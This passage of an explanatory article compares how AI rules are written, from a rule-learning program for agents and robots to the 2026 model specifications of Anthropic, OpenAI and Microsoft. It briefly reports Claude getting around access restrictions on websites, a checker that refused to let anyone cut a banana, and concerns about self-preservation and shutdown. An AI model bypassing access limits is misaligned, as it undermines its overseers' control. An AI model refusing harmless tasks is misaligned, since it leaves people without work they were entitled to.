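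Their program collects the cases where the rules' decisions differ from the users' judgments. It then looks for a feature that separates the wrongly blocked cases from the wrongly allowed ones and tries adding it to a rule. For example, a rule that blocks every command to delete files might gain an exception for temporary files. The program keeps a change only if the revised rules do better on the whole set of examples. The rules stopped changing within four or five rounds, and in the best case the program removed 94% of the false alarms while still catching most unsafe actions. The rules remained short enough for a person to check.

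The tests used 291 recorded sessions, some from agents that run code and some from simulated robots. In each area, the rules could use only 16 to 24 features, such as "carrying liquid" or "near a danger zone". If no feature describes ammonia, no number of examples will produce a rule about it. The method also works only if somebody noticed that an action was unsafe, so it suits spills better than toxic gas.

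### How AI companies write their models' rules

AI companies have faced the same choice with chatbots and software agents, which have been used far more than household robots. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with a constitution that was little more than the principle "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it surprisingly well. For example, they did not express a desire for power or self-preservation, although the principle mentions neither. More detailed constitutions still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. The models are now old, but the results are similar to those for robot constitutions, where a short principle did well in general and specific rules helped with specific problems.

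Companies later published much longer documents, but writing a detailed rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against over 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%, even though other models from the same companies judged the answers.

Another 2025 study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for faults in the documents themselves. Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate principles, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models behaved very differently from one another in over 70,000 scenarios. Such disagreement often pointed to principles that contradicted each other or wording that could be read in several ways. Because the researchers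 sought hard cases, the number is a poor guide to how often models disagree in everyday use. But the study does show a drawback of length, since a document with 100 principles has 4,950 pairs that might conflict.

Three documents from 2026 give different reasons for how much they leave to judgement. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules cannot anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic, and explains its reasoning for most of its other guidance.

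Another reason Anthropic gives, which has no close parallel in law, is that training a model to follow a narrow rule may change its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. If Anthropic is right, a bad rule in a robot's training could do damage in situations the rule doesn't cover. A rule that the robot only reads, or that a separate filter enforces, carries less of this risk.

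OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, with faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation, and drops much of the detailed advice on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It still sets firm boundaries, and treats an instruction as usually the clearest sign of what a person wants.

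According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), Microsoft's draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before putting it into use from 2027.

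Anthropic and OpenAI mainly worry about rules that give bad results in cases nobody foresaw, while Microsoft mainly worries about a model deciding that a rule doesn't apply to it. The checker's refusal to let anyone cut a banana is evidence for the first worry, and Claude's getting around access restrictions on real websites is evidence for the second. A company can respond to both by keeping firm rules for a few severe, recognisable hazards and relying on judgement elsewhere, as all three documents do to some extent.

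None of the three companies wrote its document mainly for robots. A software agent can usually abandon a task without hurting anyone, but a robot told to "fail the task" while frying an egg also needs a rule about turning off the burner.
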